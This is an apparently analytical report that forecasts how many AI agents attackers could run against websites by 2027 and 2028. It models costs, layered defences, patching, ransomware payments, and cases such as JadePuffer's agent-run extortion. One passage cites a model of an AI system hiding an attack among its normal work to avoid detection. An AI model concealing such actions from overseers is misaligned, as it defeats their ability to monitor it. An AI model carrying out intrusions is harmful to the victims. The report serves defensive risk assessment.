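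RAND's two studies of the same hacking challenges show how much it matters whether AI acts on its own. In the first, people with and without technical backgrounds worked on the challenges for up to eight hours, some with help from the leading chatbots of August 2025. RAND found no statistically significant benefit from the chatbots, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then tested Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, on the same challenges. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a program got stuck.

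A chatbot user has to carry out each step, notice when it fails and describe the failure well enough to get useful advice, whereas an agent does all of this itself. But the agents in this comparison also ran on better models, from 2026, while the people used chatbots from August 2025. Running the 2025 models as agents, or giving the people 2026 chatbots, would have separated the two effects. The challenges had no defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues call for tests that include them.

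One AI model also used progress that a different model had left behind on the same system, which saved time and money. This matters for large campaigns because a target that one attacker has broken into and the owner has only partly repaired may be cheaper for the next attacker to break into.

### Why better models don't need as many more agents

Suppose an operator sends one agent to each of 1,000 websites. On 45 of them, the easiest weakness would take an expert half an hour to find and exploit. On another 90 it would take four hours, and on 200 it would take 32 hours. The other 665 have no weakness that an agent could use. The curve from earlier, with β equal to 1, gives the expected number of break-ins as the model's 50% horizon grows:

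| 50% time horizon | Half-hour sites (45) | Four-hour sites (90) | 32-hour sites (200) | Total break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 | 18 | 6 | 54 |
| 2 hours | 36 | 30 | 12 | 78 |
| 4 hours | 40 | 45 | 22 | 107 |
| 8 hours | 42 | 60 | 40 | 142 |

With a longer horizon, the agent succeeds more often against sites it could already break into and starts to succeed against sites that were almost out of reach. The gain on the easy sites soon runs out because the agent already gets into most of them. Making the horizon eight times longer leads to 2.6 times as many break-ins from the same 1,000 attempts.

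Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows a similar pattern. On challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, Astra succeeded in 63% of easy cases, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At these levels, Astra would therefore find 2 to 4.5 times as many flaws as Sol in the same number of attempts. Neither model solved any of the hardest, "elite" challenges.

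By Little's law, the number of agents running at once depends on how often attempts start and how long they last, and neither depends directly on the horizon. A better model may make attempts longer, by continuing on hard targets where a weaker one would give up, or shorter, by finishing sooner. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An operator starting ten runs a day would have about 18 under way at once with the older model and about six with the newer one.

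If the operator instead spent the same amount of money on either model, the number of agents would hardly change, because both cost $10 to $11 per hour of running time. At $1,000 an hour, an operator could run about 100 attempts at once with GPT-6 Astra and about 92 with GPT-6.2 Astra. But the newer model would complete about six break-ins an hour, compared with just over two for the older one. These figures use medians where the calculation needs means, and they come from one test with the safeguards off, but they show that ability can improve without the number of agents rising.

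Better models can still lead to more agents by making unprofitable attacks profitable. If each attempt in the invented example costs $5, the 1,000 attempts cost $5,000. That is about $93 per break-in for a model with a one-hour horizon and about $35 for one with an eight-hour horizon. An operator who earns $50 from an average break-in would lose money with the first model and have no reason to run agents. With the second, the operator would make a profit of about $2,100 and have good reason to run as many as possible. The number of agents may therefore grow in jumps, as each kind of target becomes worth attacking, even if the models improve smoothly.

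## What limits the number of agents besides computing power?

A criminal group that can afford a thousand agents has no reason to run them all unless the extra attempts earn more than they cost. Extra attempts are profitable against some targets but almost worthless against others, and much of the difference comes from how many defences an agent has to get past.

### Layers of defence

Lohn models this trade-off for agents creative enough to make independent attempts. Suppose a target has n defences, such as a firewall, a password and software that flags odd behaviour, and each fails to stop an attempt with probability p. An attempt succeeds only if all the defences fail, which has probability p<sup>n</sup>. The chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p<sup>n</sup>)<sup>N</sup>, so the chance of at least one breach is

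L = 1 − (1 − p<sup>n</sup>)<sup>N</sup>

While a breach remains unlikely, each attempt adds about p<sup>n</sup> to that chance, so L ≈ Np<sup>n</sup>. Rearranging gives the number of attempts that a target can withstand if its owner accepts a breach risk of L:

N ≈ L / p<sup>n</sup>

In Lohn's main example, the owner accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000 and has ten defences against five attempts. Each defence can then fail up to 43% of the time. Every further defence multiplies the number of attempts the target can withstand at that risk by 1/0.43, or about 2.3. Fifteen such defences withstand about 315 attempts, twenty about 21,000 and twenty-five about 1.5 million.

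Few targets of opportunity have that many. Lohn notes that an exposed web service may have only a couple of defences, such as a firewall and a check on what visitors type in. The table applies p = 0.43 to targets with different numbers of defences and uses NorForge's estimate of $5 per attempt for the Cairn campaign.

| Defences | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Break-ins from 1,000 attempts on different targets | Cost per break-in |
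|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 430 | $12 |
| 2 | 18% | 185 | $27 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 15 | $340 |
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.2 | $23,000 |

Against targets with one or two defences, an operator who doubles the number of attempts can expect twice as many break-ins and will probably profit from them, but a thousand attempts against targets with ten defences will probably all fail. A spy agency might pay $23,000 to get into a particular ministry, but nobody would pay that to get into a random online shop.

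### Attackers that learn

Lohn also considers attackers that remember what worked. Once they break a defence, it stays broken. On average they fail (1 − p)/p times before each success, so breaking n defences takes n(1 − p)/p failed attempts. If each attempt goes unnoticed with probability u, then the chance that at least one of N<sub>A</sub> attackers breaks every defence unnoticed is

L = 1 − (1 − u<sup>n(1 − p)/p</sup>)<sup>N<sub>A</sub></sup>

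In Lohn's example, 100,000 separate attackers face 15 defences, each of which takes 20 attempts to break on average, and the defender notices 5% of attempts. Getting through all 15 takes an average of 285 failed attempts, and an attacker has about one chance in 2.2 million of making that many unnoticed. The risk that at least one of the 100,000 gets in is 4.4%. Doubling the number of attackers raises that risk to 8.6%, while doubling the number of defences instead cuts it from 4.4% to about 1 in 50 million.

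This example makes the defences look stronger than they are. It uses the average number of failures, but some attackers are lucky and fail far less often, and they are the ones most likely to get in. The chance of breaking one defence unnoticed should be added up over every possible number of failures, k:

Σ p(1 − p)<sup>k</sup>u<sup>k</sup> = p / (1 − u(1 − p))

With Lohn's numbers this is 0.51, and the chance of breaking all 15 defences is about 1 in 22,000. At least one of the 100,000 attackers is therefore 99% likely to succeed. Getting the risk back under 5% takes 22 defences. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, because a few more defences make up for a huge number of attackers, but 15 are not enough.

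By the corrected formula, a single learning attacker breaks one such defence unnoticed 51% of the time, two 26% of the time and ten 0.13% of the time. These figures assume that somebody notices 5% of attempts and, as Lohn assumes, repairs every broken defence afterwards. A dental practice may have nobody watching for attacks. If every attempt goes unnoticed (u = 1), the formula gives a 100% chance of success against any number of defences, and the only limit is how long the operator is willing to pay.

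### Copies share blind spots

Attempts by the same model are not independent. Suppose an agent gets into half of the targets it tries. If attempts were independent, at least one of five agents sent against the same target would succeed 97% of the time. Now suppose the model can't recognise the weakness at 40% of targets and finds it five times out of six at the rest. One agent still succeeds half the time, but sending five agents, or even five hundred, raises the success rate to only 60%.

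Some evidence suggests that even different models share blind spots. In the test by Wiz and Irregular, models from three companies all failed on the same one of ten websites. Shared blind spots limit how many agents are worth sending against one target. They matter less to an operator with many targets, who can send the next agent to a different one.

Defences are not always independent either. If one stolen administrator password can switch off all ten layers, they protect the target about as well as a single layer would.

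Lohn also simplifies by treating all defences as equally strong. For a single target, this overestimates the attacker's chances, because a mix of strong and weak defences with the same average p is harder to get through. Two defences that each fail 43% of the time let 18% of attempts through, while a pair that fail 6% and 80% of the time let through about 5%. Across many targets, averaging the number of defences underestimates break-ins. If 500 firms have one defence and 500 have nine, the average is five, for which the table above gives 15 break-ins from 1,000 attempts. The real number would be about 215, nearly all at the firms with one defence. Estimates for targets of opportunity should therefore start from the weakest firms, not the average one.

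### The pool of weak targets

Those 215 break-ins happen only once, because many of the easy targets are already compromised or fixed when the same operator, or a rival using the same framework, goes through the list again.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, tries to explain why at least 95% of internet users escaped account hijacking each year although most ignored security advice. It argues that an attacker who targets everyone has to make a profit on average across all of them. In one example, 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password, a program could find the dog's name online for 1%, and it could find the bank username for 1%, so the attack works on one person in a million. If 100 attackers try it, they get into the same accounts and have to share the money, which cuts the average return another hundredfold.

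Agents weaken part of this argument, which depends on nobody being able to afford to look for each person's weakest point. At $5 per attempt, attackers can now afford to do this for businesses. But the number of weak targets is still finite, and attackers who use similar models will find the same ones.

Owners drain the pool by repairing their systems, and new flaws refill it. Suppose r websites become weak each month, owners fix a share d of the weak ones and agents break into a share a. If owners also fix a site after a break-in, the number of weak sites settles at r/(d + a), and

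break-ins per month = ra / (d + a)

However many agents attack, the number of break-ins per month can't stay above r, the number of sites that become weak each month. The table shows an invented country with 100,000 small-business websites, where r is 1,000. Owners fix 20% of weak sites each month, and half of all attempts on weak sites succeed. Each attempt takes one agent ten hours and costs $5.

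| Attempts per month, all operators | Concurrent agents | Weak sites remaining | Break-ins per month | Cost per break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 140 | 4,000 | 200 | $250 |
| 40,000 | 560 | 2,500 | 500 | $400 |
| 160,000 | 2,200 | 1,000 | 800 | $1,000 |

Sixteen times as many agents produce only four times as many break-ins. If the average break-in earns $400, operators will stop adding agents when they collectively run about 560, even if they could afford thousands.

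Faster patching reduces the number of agents by more than the drop in break-ins suggests. If owners fix 40% of weak sites a month, 10,000 attempts still produce 111 break-ins, but each break-in costs $450, so attackers who earn $400 from each one lose money. Even the first few attempts would only break even, so attackers would have no reason to run agents.

System owners can be very slow to patch. In a 2026 extortion case known as JadePuffer, the attackers got in through a flaw that the software's vendor had fixed in April 2025. Michael Clark of Sysdig, the cloud security company that found the case, expects agents to make trying every old flaw almost free, so that "the long tail of unpatched systems becomes more exposed, not less" (TechTarget, *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns*). Each newly published flaw adds more targets. Ransbotham and Mitra (2013), in *The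 Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found that when a flaw was made public immediately, attacks spread sooner and reached slightly more systems, but their total volume was slightly lower. They describe a race between attackers and security companies, and agents could speed up both sides.

### Turning break-ins into money

An attacker still has to make money from a break-in. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* includes this step by multiplying the gains by the chance that nobody, such as a bank's fraud team, stops the theft. In the terms used for costs earlier, if outsiders block a share f of the gains, an attempt pays only when

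(1 − f) × s × g > c

where s is the success rate, g the average gain from a break-in and c the cost of an attempt. Cairn's break-ins cost about $50 each. If banks and uncooperative victims block 90% of the gains, the average break-in has to be worth $500 on paper.

*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) traces where the money goes when a thief empties a bank account. The thief can't keep a direct transfer, because banks can reverse it. Instead, the thief might send $9,000 to a "money mule", a person recruited with a story about a job, who keeps $900 and sends on $8,100 by irreversible wire transfer. The bank then reverses the first transfer, which leaves the mule $8,100 in debt. Most mules can be used for only one transfer. A single botnet was stealing banking passwords at a rate of 303,000 a year, and using all of those passwords would have taken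 about as many mules. One estimate from 2010 put the ratio of stolen credentials to mule capacity as high as 10,000 to 1.

*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) finds the same pattern in studies of spam, fake pharmacies and underground markets. It concludes that the means of starting attacks are cheap and easy to expand, while ways of getting money out are scarce and slow to grow. For example, a handful of banks handled most purchases from spam adverts.

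Somebody also has to sort what the agents steal, and most of it can be worthless, as it was in the app-signing campaign. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats this as a problem of false positives, meaning targets that take effort and yield nothing. As good victims become rarer, the share of them that an attacker can profitably pursue falls sharply.

Extortion doesn't require money mules, since victims can pay in cryptocurrency, but it takes the criminals' time. Suppose four criminals work a combined 640 hours a month, and each victim takes ten hours of reading stolen files, writing demands and negotiating. They can handle 64 victims a month. At Cairn's success rate of about 8%, that takes 800 attempts, and at ten hours per attempt, 11 concurrent agents are enough. If only one break-in in ten is worth pursuing, they need about 110 agents. Any more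 would only produce break-ins that nobody has time to exploit, unless the group sells the access or automates the negotiation.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that the average price of access to a victim fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to TodayOnChain. TodayOnChain attributes the fall partly to cheap software and AI-assisted tools. Prices would be expected to fall if breaking in were becoming easier than making use of the access. The fall could also mean that sellers are offering smaller victims, and Florêncio and Herley warn that asking prices on criminal markets are not evidence of sales.

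Victims are also less willing to pay. Claimed ransomware attacks rose by 50% in 2025, but the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28%, The Record reports from Chainalysis's data. Chainalysis has identified about $820 million in payments for 2025 and expects the total to reach $900 million as it finds more. That would be about the same as in 2024, so the average claimed attack would have earned about a third less. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, reports in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) that the share of its clients who paid also fell to a record low in the second quarter of 2026.

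Some gangs have responded by putting more work into each victim. According to Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025), 99% of the ransomware market used to be "purely opportunistic" in choosing victims, but some groups now concentrate on particular industries. One group that targets law firms has even sent people to their offices, a task that more agents would not help much with.

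### Can agents do the extortion too?

JadePuffer, which Sysdig disclosed on 1 July 2026, is the best evidence that agents could take over this work as well. A person set up the infrastructure and chose the victim, and an AI agent ran the rest of the attack, including encrypting 1,342 configuration records and writing the ransom note. The agent handled the extortion badly. It never saved the encryption key, so paying could not have restored the data, and the payment address appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation. ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports Clark's view that the address was either a coincidence or the model's invention.

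About three weeks later the attackers returned to the same system with ransomware built to destroy AI models. Sysdig estimates that replacing a model could cost the victim $75,000 to $500,000. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* reports that the attackers had fixed the problem with the key by then. But Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* notes that the ransomware could not steal data and that the group had no site for leaking it, so a victim with good backups would have had little reason to pay.

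ZeroFox thinks ransomware run by people still earns more per break-in than ransomware run by agents. The human-directed Claude Code scheme of 2025 demanded between $75,000 and more than $500,000 from each victim. The big gangs depend on victims believing that payment will get their files back, so they have a reason to wait until agents are reliable. ZeroFox therefore expects agents to bring in new, less skilled operators rather than displace the established ones. New methods have typically taken 12 to 18 months to spread widely among ransomware groups, which would put widespread use of agents between July 2027 and January 2028.

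The work that follows a break-in therefore limits attackers now, but probably only temporarily for tasks that consist of reading and writing. A model can already sort stolen files, and negotiating by message is not obviously harder than breaking into a network. However, automation does not make victims more willing to pay, and it could make them less willing if decryption tools that don't work become common.

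This limit also applies mainly to criminals. Spies don't need to sell anything, though somebody has to decide which stolen material matters. CrowdStrike confirmed later activity at only nine of Vapor Panda's roughly 140 likely victims. The group may have lacked the people to follow up, or CrowdStrike may not have seen all of the group's activity.

Not all attackers respond to better AI by making more attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies attempts per attacker by the number of attackers, and finds that AI increases the total for most groups but reduces it for espionage by the most capable states. This is likely because a state with few targets needs fewer attempts when each is more likely to succeed.

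### What defenders can change

Defenders can use agents as well, to watch more alerts and run more defences than their staff could manage. Whether this helps depends on speed. In another of Lohn's formulas, the chance that an intruder gets through n defences before anyone notices is

e<sup>−λτn</sup>

where λ is the rate at which defenders detect an intruder and τ is the time the intruder needs to get past each defence. If λτ is 1, an intruder has a 0.005% chance against ten defences. If agents make the intruder ten times faster and detection does not improve, the chance rises to 37%. If both sides speed up tenfold, nothing changes for a single attempt, though faster attackers can make more of them.

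JadePuffer's agent went from a failed login to a working fix in 31 seconds, far too fast for a person who checks alerts in the morning to intervene. But it was also noisy, as Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos told TechTarget, so software that reacts immediately could have a good chance of stopping such an agent. Defenders can also slow intruders, for example by locking accounts after failed logins or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

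Small organisations will find most of this difficult. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, concludes that AI will help attackers in some ways and defenders in others, and notes that smaller organisations can't afford large or highly skilled security teams. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on "trailing-edge" organisations, those slowest to adopt new defences, because AI could produce far more attacks by replacing human labour. The companies that supply these organisations' software and hosting may be best placed to protect them. A hosting company that updates 50,000 customers' websites overnight could shrink the pool of vulnerable targets more than years of advice to the websites' owners.

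Patching can't stop every attack. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, found that exploited flaws were the root cause of 18% of ransomware attacks, down 14 percentage points in a year. Malicious email accounted for 26% and phishing for 24%. Perfect patching would have prevented fewer than one in five of these attacks. It would probably do more against campaigns like Cairn's, in which agents look for weak websites, but operators could respond by switching their agents to email.

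When one person runs hundreds of agents, a single arrest can stop them all. But cheap frameworks bring in new operators. By Little's law, if police halve the length of the average criminal career while better tools triple the number of newcomers, the number of active operators still rises by half. Action against money laundering may work better, because many operators rely on the same few services. TodayOnChain lists such action, along with regulatory scrutiny and large organisations' refusal to pay, among the reasons ransom payments did not grow in 2025 despite the rise in attacks.

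## How many agents could attackers run by the end of 2027 and of 2028?

Attackers could be running about 50,000 agents at once at the end of 2027 and 250,000 at the end of 2028, according to a rough estimate based on the number of operators, how much they spend and what an agent costs to run. The true figure could plausibly be 25 times higher or lower for 2027 and 60 times higher or lower for 2028. None of the main published forecasts of AI-run attacks includes a number of agents. Most predict that attacks will become more common or that models will become better at hacking.

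### What forecasters have predicted

CrowdStrike's October 2026 forecast covers the next 12 months. According to Mynavi News, the company considers it almost certain that agent-run intrusions will become more numerous and sophisticated, and thinks that attackers with little skill may run campaigns on the scale of organised criminal or state-linked groups. KV.by reports that they will be able to do so, but Mynavi's "may" is probably right, because CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that agents are turning basic intrusions into a commodity.

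This assessment is hard to turn into a number of agents, partly because "scale" could refer to targets, victims or money, and partly because attacks vary in how long they take. CrowdStrike finds that agents often reach their objective within an hour, whereas Cairn's successful break-ins took about 23 hours. By Little's law, an operator who starts ten attempts an hour needs ten agents running at once if each attempt takes one hour, and 230 if each takes 23. A forecast of more attacks is therefore compatible with very different numbers of agents.

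*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) summarises the UK NCSC's outlook to 2027. The NCSC thinks AI will almost certainly make intrusions more effective and efficient, increasing the frequency and intensity of attacks. It expected only highly capable attackers to benefit fully from leading models in the near term, while a wider group adapted commercial and open-source ones. That forecast has held up fairly well, since the busiest known opportunistic campaign seems to have run mostly on a cheap Chinese model.

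Koch forecast in May 2026 that, in the first six months, attackers would write more convincing phishing emails and exploit newly announced flaws faster. From six to 18 months, agents would do some of the reconnaissance and help to combine exploits. From 18 to 36 months, criminals would sell packaged agent workflows to other criminals, and more attackers could run campaigns with many steps. That last period would start in November 2027, but the Cairn operator was running such campaigns in September 2026, and iTnews reports that a commercial edition of ARTEX, called ARTEX PRO, was already circulating that autumn. Koch's timing therefore looks about a year too slow. Koch also doubts that every small criminal will become an advanced hacker, and expects most to use what more skilled people have packaged. If so, the number of operators could grow quickly even if the number of skilled attackers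 doesn't.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supports AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. Dean defines an AI's hacking horizon as the length of hacking task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a top five-person team. He forecasts that the leading American company's best internal model will have a horizon of five hours in December 2026, 24 hours in April 2027, 400 hours in August 2027 and 200,000 hours in December 2027.

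Dean then converts these horizons into "top human equivalents". For August 2027, 400 hours times five people, divided by an eight-hour working day, gives 250 top hackers. This figure measures how much human work the model could replace in a day, not the number of agents. The same work might take one very fast agent or a thousand slow ones. The conversion is also generous, because Dean's definition of top human equivalents requires the AI to complete 95% of tasks, while the horizon requires only 50%.

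So far Dean's numbers have been reasonable. Five hours of work by five people is 25 person-hours, and METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, though mostly on software tasks. The forecast for 2027 is much more aggressive. Going from five hours to 200,000 in a year means doubling about every 24 days, compared with METR's 3.6 months. This depends on the scenario's assumption that AI will be speeding up AI research a thousandfold by December 2027. Even if that happened inside one company, it would be little evidence of what agents criminals could run.

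A model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, written during a 2023 research fellowship, does include the number of agents, but as an input. It estimates how long an attack takes:

T = W / (N × V × F)

W is the number of skilled-human hours the attack requires, N the number of agents, V their speed compared with a person, and F the share of their actions that serve the attack. The model describes an AI system that hides an attack among its normal work, so F is often 1%. An attacker's own agents don't need to hide the attack from their operator, so F can be 100%.

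The post puts the work in a major state-run operation at 10,000 hours or more. At five times human speed and running day and night, agents could do that in 30 days with

N = 10,000 / (5 × 720) ≈ 3

It roughly estimates that the SolarWinds operation, in which hackers reached US government networks through a software supplier, took 64,000 hours of work, which would require 18 agents. These numbers assume that the agents are as good as professional hackers and can divide the work perfectly. Even if they fall well short on both, one attack doesn't need many agents. An operator who attacks whatever vulnerable targets they find runs hundreds of agents because there are hundreds of targets.

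### When agents could do a month's work

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy tried to forecast when agents could run long campaigns against well-defended networks. It extended the trends in time horizons until they reached tasks that take a skilled person a month. The trends reach that point in late 2028 for software tasks, using a doubling time of seven months, and in 2030 for hacking tasks, using eight months.

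Redoing the calculation takes one formula. If the horizon is now h hours and doubles every d months, it will reach H hours after

d × log<sub>2</sub>(H / h) months

The horizon has to double about 2.6 times to get from METR's 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes nine and a half months, which brings the software date forward from late 2028 to about September 2027.

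For hacking, the best starting point is Lyptus Research's result for GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026, along with its doubling time of 5.7 months. At that rate, the model's 3.1-hour horizon with a budget of two million tokens would grow to a month of work by about November 2028. Its 10.5-hour horizon with ten million tokens would reach a month around January 2028. Both dates could be too late, because newer models have exceeded the trends AISI fitted to hacking tasks.

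Part of the difference between the old and new software dates may reflect a change of tests. METR's 27 hours come from a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, while the seven-month doubling time comes from older tasks. Software tasks with checkable answers also differ from a long intrusion, where an agent may not know whether a step worked. The Institute was also trying to estimate when systems could keep their computing power and avoid detection for weeks, which no time horizon measures.

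Month-long horizons matter most to well-defended organisations. The Cairn operator's agents broke into more than 100 sites in attempts that typically took less than a day, so the number of agents sent against targets of opportunity depends more on how much attackers can spend than on when agents reach month-long horizons.

### What an hour of an agent's time costs

An illustrative estimate can start from spending:

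agents at once = operators × (hourly spending per operator / cost per agent-hour)

NorForge estimated that the average Cairn task cost about $5, and successful ones took about 23 hours. Dividing the cost by the time gives about $0.22 per agent-hour. At that price, $1 million a year, or $114 an hour, would pay for about 525 agents running continuously.

The $0.22 is rough because the $5 includes failed attempts, while the 23 hours covers only successes. Using total spending avoids this mismatch. The operator spent about $10 an hour, or $0.20 per attempt-hour if 50 attempts were under way and $0.66 if 15 were. Each attempt may also have used several agents. With three agents per attempt, $0.22 per attempt-hour would be about $0.07 per agent-hour.

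An intrusion by Vapor Panda, the Chinese-linked espionage group, provides a check on these costs for a harder kind of target. Help Net Security reports that the intrusion's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, which would cost $28 to $56 at the 2 to 4 cents per million that the app-signing operator paid. That is 11 to 21 cents an hour if the intrusion lasted the full 11 days that CrowdStrike observed, or $1.17 to $2.33 an hour if it lasted one day. Both estimates leave out the agents that carried out the plans, so the real cost was higher. GPT-6 Astra cost about $10 an hour on AISI's hardest simulated network, roughly 50 times as much as a Cairn attempt, so the choice of model can matter more than anything else in this calculation.

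### How many operators there are

The best counts of agent-run attacks come from CrowdStrike. It tracked 26 in roughly the 30 days before early September (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*), then about 45 in September and 126 in October, when the month was not quite over (Kapko, 2026, *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*). These are counts of attacks, not operators, and include only the attacks CrowdStrike noticed.

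Counts of attack framework installations can overstate the number of attackers. Check Point found 1,608 ARTEX installations open to the internet, but some probably belong to legitimate testers, and one operator can have several. Fagerland found about two dozen Cairn installations in malicious use, but The Ritz Herald's *One Hacker, $5,000, More Than 100 Breaches* reports that NorForge linked 14 control panels to the operator of the main campaign. If those 14 were among the two dozen, the rest could belong to about ten people at most.

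A reasonable guess for the end of 2026 is 500 active operators worldwide, where "active" means having agents at work against targets of opportunity on an average day. This guess allows for other frameworks and for operators who left nothing exposed. The number could easily be as low as 100 or as high as 2,500.

The number of agents attackers run will almost certainly grow. iTnews reports that localised versions of ARTEX are circulating, and Google has seen several groups using the framework, including extortion crews. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* reports that the security company Bitsight has seen a surge in discussion of autonomous agents on criminal forums.

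The rate of growth is much harder to estimate. CrowdStrike's count nearly tripled between September and October. If it kept tripling every month, the company would see about 600 million attacks in December 2027, so growth has to slow a great deal. Some of the increase probably comes from analysts getting better at recognising agents. The central path assumes the number of operators quadruples in 2027 and grows by a factor of 2.5 in 2028. Both figures could be far too low if a single product became popular, or too high if operators had a few unprofitable months.

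### What operators spend

Known budgets are small. The app-signing operator spent $2 to $4 an hour, and the Cairn operator, the busiest that Fagerland observed, spent about $10. At the app-signing operator's prices, the tokens for the cryptocurrency operator's whole four-day campaign would have cost less than $10.

The formula uses the mean spending across all operators, which a few large spenders can raise a lot. A state-backed group with $10 million a year spends $1,142 an hour, as much as 228 operators who each spend $5 an hour. Most such groups choose specific targets, so they would not belong in the total. But if ten of them started attacking whatever was weak, they would more than double the central estimate for 2027.

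Average spending should rise as operators reinvest what they earn, but newcomers will limit the increase, since many will try a free framework with a few dollars of tokens and give up. The central path therefore has average spending rising only from $3 to $7 an hour over two years.

The cost per agent-hour could rise or fall. The price of running a model of a given skill level has fallen steeply, so agents would become much cheaper if attackers kept using models as good as today's. But attackers can instead spend the savings on better models or on agents that use tokens faster. The central estimate is that the cost falls from $0.20 by about a third in two years, with a range from a tenfold fall to a fivefold rise.

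The table shows the central value of each input, with its 90% range in brackets. The true value has a 5% chance of being below the range and a 5% chance of being above it. The ranges are judgements informed by the evidence, not measurements.

| Input | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active operators | 500 (100–2,500) | 2,000 (200–20,000) | 5,000 (250–100,000) |
| Average spending per hour | $3 ($0.75–$12) | $5 ($1–$25) | $7 ($1–$50) |
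| Cost per agent-hour | $0.22 ($0.07–$0.70) | $0.20 ($0.04–$1) | $0.14 ($0.02–$1) |
| Agents per operator (central) | 14 | 25 | 50 |

### Combining the ranges

Combining the extreme values of all three inputs would exaggerate the uncertainty. For the end of 2027, the lowest result would be 200 agents, from 200 operators each spending $1 an hour on agents that cost $1 an hour. The highest would be 12.5 million, from 20,000 operators each spending $25 an hour on agents that cost 4 cents an hour. Each input has only a 5% chance of being that extreme, and all three are very unlikely to be extreme in the same direction.

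The usual method is to combine the ranges on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying inputs becomes adding their logarithms. Each range in the table stretches equally far above and below its central value in ratio terms. In 2027 the number of operators could be ten times higher or lower than 2,000, and spending and cost could each be five times higher or lower. The base-10 logarithms of these factors are 1.0, 0.7 and 0.7. If the inputs are independent and each follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the combined figure is the square root of the sum of the squares:

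√(1.0² + 0.7² + 0.7²) ≈ 1.41

The central estimate is 2,000 × $5 / $0.20 = 50,000 agents, but the total could be about 25 times higher or lower, since 10<sup>1.41</sup> is about 25. The same calculation for each date gives the following paths.

| Path | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 2,000 | 4,200 |
| Central | 7,000 | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| High | 76,000 | 1.3 million | 15 million |

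If the input ranges are right, there is a 5% chance that the actual number in each year will be below the low figure and a 5% chance that it will be above the high one. The low figure for 2028 is below the central figure for 2026, so attackers could be running fewer agents in two years than they are now. That could happen if most operators found that their break-ins earned nothing, as the cryptocurrency operator's did.

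On the assumptions behind the table, the average of the possible outcomes for the end of 2027 is about 350,000 agents, seven times the central figure, because a few very large outcomes pull it up. Someone deciding how much to spend on defence may care more about the average, but it depends more heavily on the least reliable part of the estimate.

### Why the number of operators matters most

The number of operators accounts for about half of the spread in 2027 (1.0² out of a total of 1.98) and slightly more than half in 2028. Knowing the exact number of operators at the end of 2027 would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of 25 to a factor of 10, while knowing the exact cost per agent-hour would reduce it only to a factor of 17. For 2028, the factor of 59 would fall to 16 with a known number of operators and to 36 with a known cost.

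The number is hard to estimate because researchers have much better evidence about what agents cost to run than about how many attackers would run them. Anyone can look up token prices and time an agent on a test network, but nobody has a count of cybercriminals, and only the sellers of packaged attack services would know how many customers they have.

The inputs also affect one another, which the method above does not account for. Cheap agents attract more operators. If low agent cost and the number of operators have a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the 2027 range widens from a factor of 25 to a factor of 43. But more operators also compete for the same weak targets, so each earns less and has less to spend. A correlation of −0.5 between the number of operators and their spending narrows the range to a factor of about 13. It is unclear which effect is stronger. Competition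 probably matters more as the total number of agents grows, because a few thousand agents across the internet will rarely go after the same targets.

### Could attackers pay for this many?

On the central path, attackers would be spending about $10,000 an hour on agents at the end of 2027, or $88 million a year. That seems affordable, since it is roughly a tenth of the $820 million in ransomware payments that Chainalysis identified for 2025. At the end of 2028 they would be spending about $310 million a year, nearly two-fifths of the same total. That is harder to believe unless attackers find ways to earn more, though they also make money by selling stolen card details and stealing cryptocurrency.

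The high path is hard to pay for. Running 1.3 million agents at 20 cents an hour would cost about $2.2 billion a year, and running 15 million at 14 cents would cost about $18 billion, so attackers could run that many only if agents were also very cheap. If criminals spent $400 million a year on agents, about half of what victims are known to have paid in ransoms in 2025, they could run about 1.1 million agents in 2027 and 2.3 million in 2028 at the cheapest prices in the ranges. The 2027 high path is just about possible, but the 2028 one is probably several times too high. This limit doesn't apply to states or to attackers who get their computing power for free.

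Attackers could also run short of targets. In the invented country with 100,000 small-business websites, attackers who earned $400 per break-in stopped adding agents at about 560. At the same ratio, it would take nine million such websites to occupy 50,000 agents and about 45 million to occupy 250,000. The internet could probably supply nine million, but 45 million may be too many, especially since some sites would be impossible for agents to find or unprofitable for operators. For both reasons, the central path for 2028 is more likely to be too high than too low.

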